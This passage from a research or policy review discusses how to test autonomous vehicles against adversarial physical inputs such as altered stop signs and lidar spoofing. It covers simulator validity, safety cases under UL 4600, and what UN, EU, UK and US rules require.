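In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) address false rejection. Like the researchers who checked whether a car had room to stop, they aim to count only avoidable crashes, but they take their standard from regulation. A collision counts against the car only if a model of a "careful and competent" driver, such as the one in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, would have avoided it. They trained simulated attackers to cause collisions that this driver would have avoided.

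On recordings of city driving, the regulation's model would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions, about twice the share for the best competing method. This comparison favours the new method because it trained its attackers to meet this standard. Two other models of a competent response would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. On roundabouts, the regulation's model would have avoided only 57.5%, partly because it can only brake. These percentages describe the quality of the test cases, not crash rates.

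Under the standard, if an attacker's printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the car's camera but a careful human would have stopped for her, the collision counts against the car.

### Simulated sensors and real ones

In the Michigan tests of Autoware, the researchers bypassed perception by giving the software the true positions of all objects, both in simulation and on the track. Autoware hit pedestrians even though it had their exact positions. The estimated crash rate leaves out every crash that a missed or false detection would cause. Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges and suggest adding simulated sensors.

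Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test for simulators. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The simulator fails because the confidence is only 83%. An improved version passes, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. A further 50,000 simulated runs give a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

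That narrow range describes the simulator and excludes the 3.4% observed on the road. A tolerance of two percentage points is also large for a rate of about 3%. Zhao and colleagues present the example as a first step. They acknowledge that a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing different failures, and that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none to compare.

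Physical attacks make the problem worse because they depend on details that a simulator can omit and still reproduce ordinary driving. A patch may work only with certain inks and in certain light. The pulsing lamp described earlier corrupts some of a camera's separate exposures, so a simulator that produces only finished images cannot reproduce the effect. Likewise, a simulator that produces finished lidar points does not model the receiver that a laser attack targets. A generative model might also smooth a printed pattern into something more typical of its training videos.

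As a practical compromise, testers can measure a sensor's errors outdoors and feed them into a driving simulation, as researchers did with altered stop signs. This captures the effects of the real ink, light and camera. However, testers have to preserve the way errors cluster in successive frames and take new measurements for each attack and each sensor.

### The safety case

A company has to combine all this evidence to decide whether to deploy a car. Many do so in a safety case, which breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For example, a company might claim that an altered stop sign will not make the car drive through a junction without stopping. It could argue that the car's map lists every stop sign and that the car obeys the map even when its cameras detect no sign, and support this with checks of the map and tests with covered signs. If a critic asked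 about a temporary sign at roadworks that is not on the map, the company would have to add evidence or restrict the claim.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate. It expects companies to monitor whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold after deployment. If someone publishes a new attack on the type of lidar a car uses, the company should therefore reassess the car's safety case.

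The people who write safety cases usually want the product approved, which weakens the cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the hazard. Independent assessors help only if they have the time, data and authority to disagree.

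Liu and colleagues object that UL 4600 and the ISO standards concentrate on the vehicle and its functions, and do not measure how it behaves in traffic. They also criticise companies for disclosing too little about their testing. Waymo, for example, has published an outline that divides hazards into those of the system's architecture, behaviour and operation in service, but outsiders cannot inspect most of the tests behind it. Developers generally resist having to prove safety by mileage, because of the cost and risk, and prefer scenario tests.

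### What regulators require

Few rules mention adversarial physical inputs, and none of those below sets a standard test for them.

| Rule or standard | Status | Evidence on adversarial physical inputs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | None on attacks, but it covers the perception weaknesses they exploit | The developer or an assessor it hires |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | An argument about security, with no set test | An independent assessor |
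| UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity | Binding in the EU and some other countries | A risk assessment, and tests that the maker chooses | A national approval authority |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | A condition of approval in countries that apply it | No specific test | A national approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on driverless vehicles | Binding for EU approval | No specific test; Regulation 155 covers security | A national approval authority |
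| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with full operation planned for late 2027 | No specific test in the Act | The government |
| US federal rules | Makers certify their own vehicles | Voluntary guidance only | NHTSA, mainly after sale |

Regulation 155 comes closest to a binding requirement. The maker must identify threats to the vehicle, reduce the risks and test its countermeasures, and the authority checks this work. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A maker could reasonably treat a sticker on a road sign as the same kind of threat, or as a perception problem outside cybersecurity.

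American guidance is much more explicit. In its 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, lidar and radar spoofing, camera blinding and attacks that cause machine-learning systems to make false detections. The guidance is not binding, and no federal authority has to approve a car's defences before the car goes on sale. States can add requirements, as California does by requiring permits for driverless operation.

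The EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours, though makers may use other measures if they can justify them. At 25 mph, the target equals one death per 250 million miles. At the 2013 rate for American human drivers, there would be 2.7 deaths over that distance. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) calls for critical systems to fail only about once in 100 million hours and says that AI components cannot currently achieve this. This target is far stricter than matching human drivers, but neither it nor the EU's includes a method of accounting for an attacker.

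Britain's Act instead requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A car that runs a stop sign because of a few stickers would seem to fail that standard, since a careful human would still recognise the sign. Regulators will have to decide whether to test for such failures or rely on the maker's own safety argument. Regulation 157 uses a similar idea of a competent driver and, as Awasthi and colleagues note, already accepts some simulation when a maker seeks approval for variants of a system. UN members have also negotiated a general regulation for automated driving systems that relies on a safety case and an audit of the maker's safety management.

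A reasonable objection to requiring a fixed set of attacks is that makers would train their detectors on the listed patterns and attackers would use others. A regulator could instead require makers to give independent testers a complete car and let them choose their own methods. Such tests would cost more and produce less uniform results, and regulators would have to keep the details of successful attacks confidential until makers had fixed the vulnerabilities.
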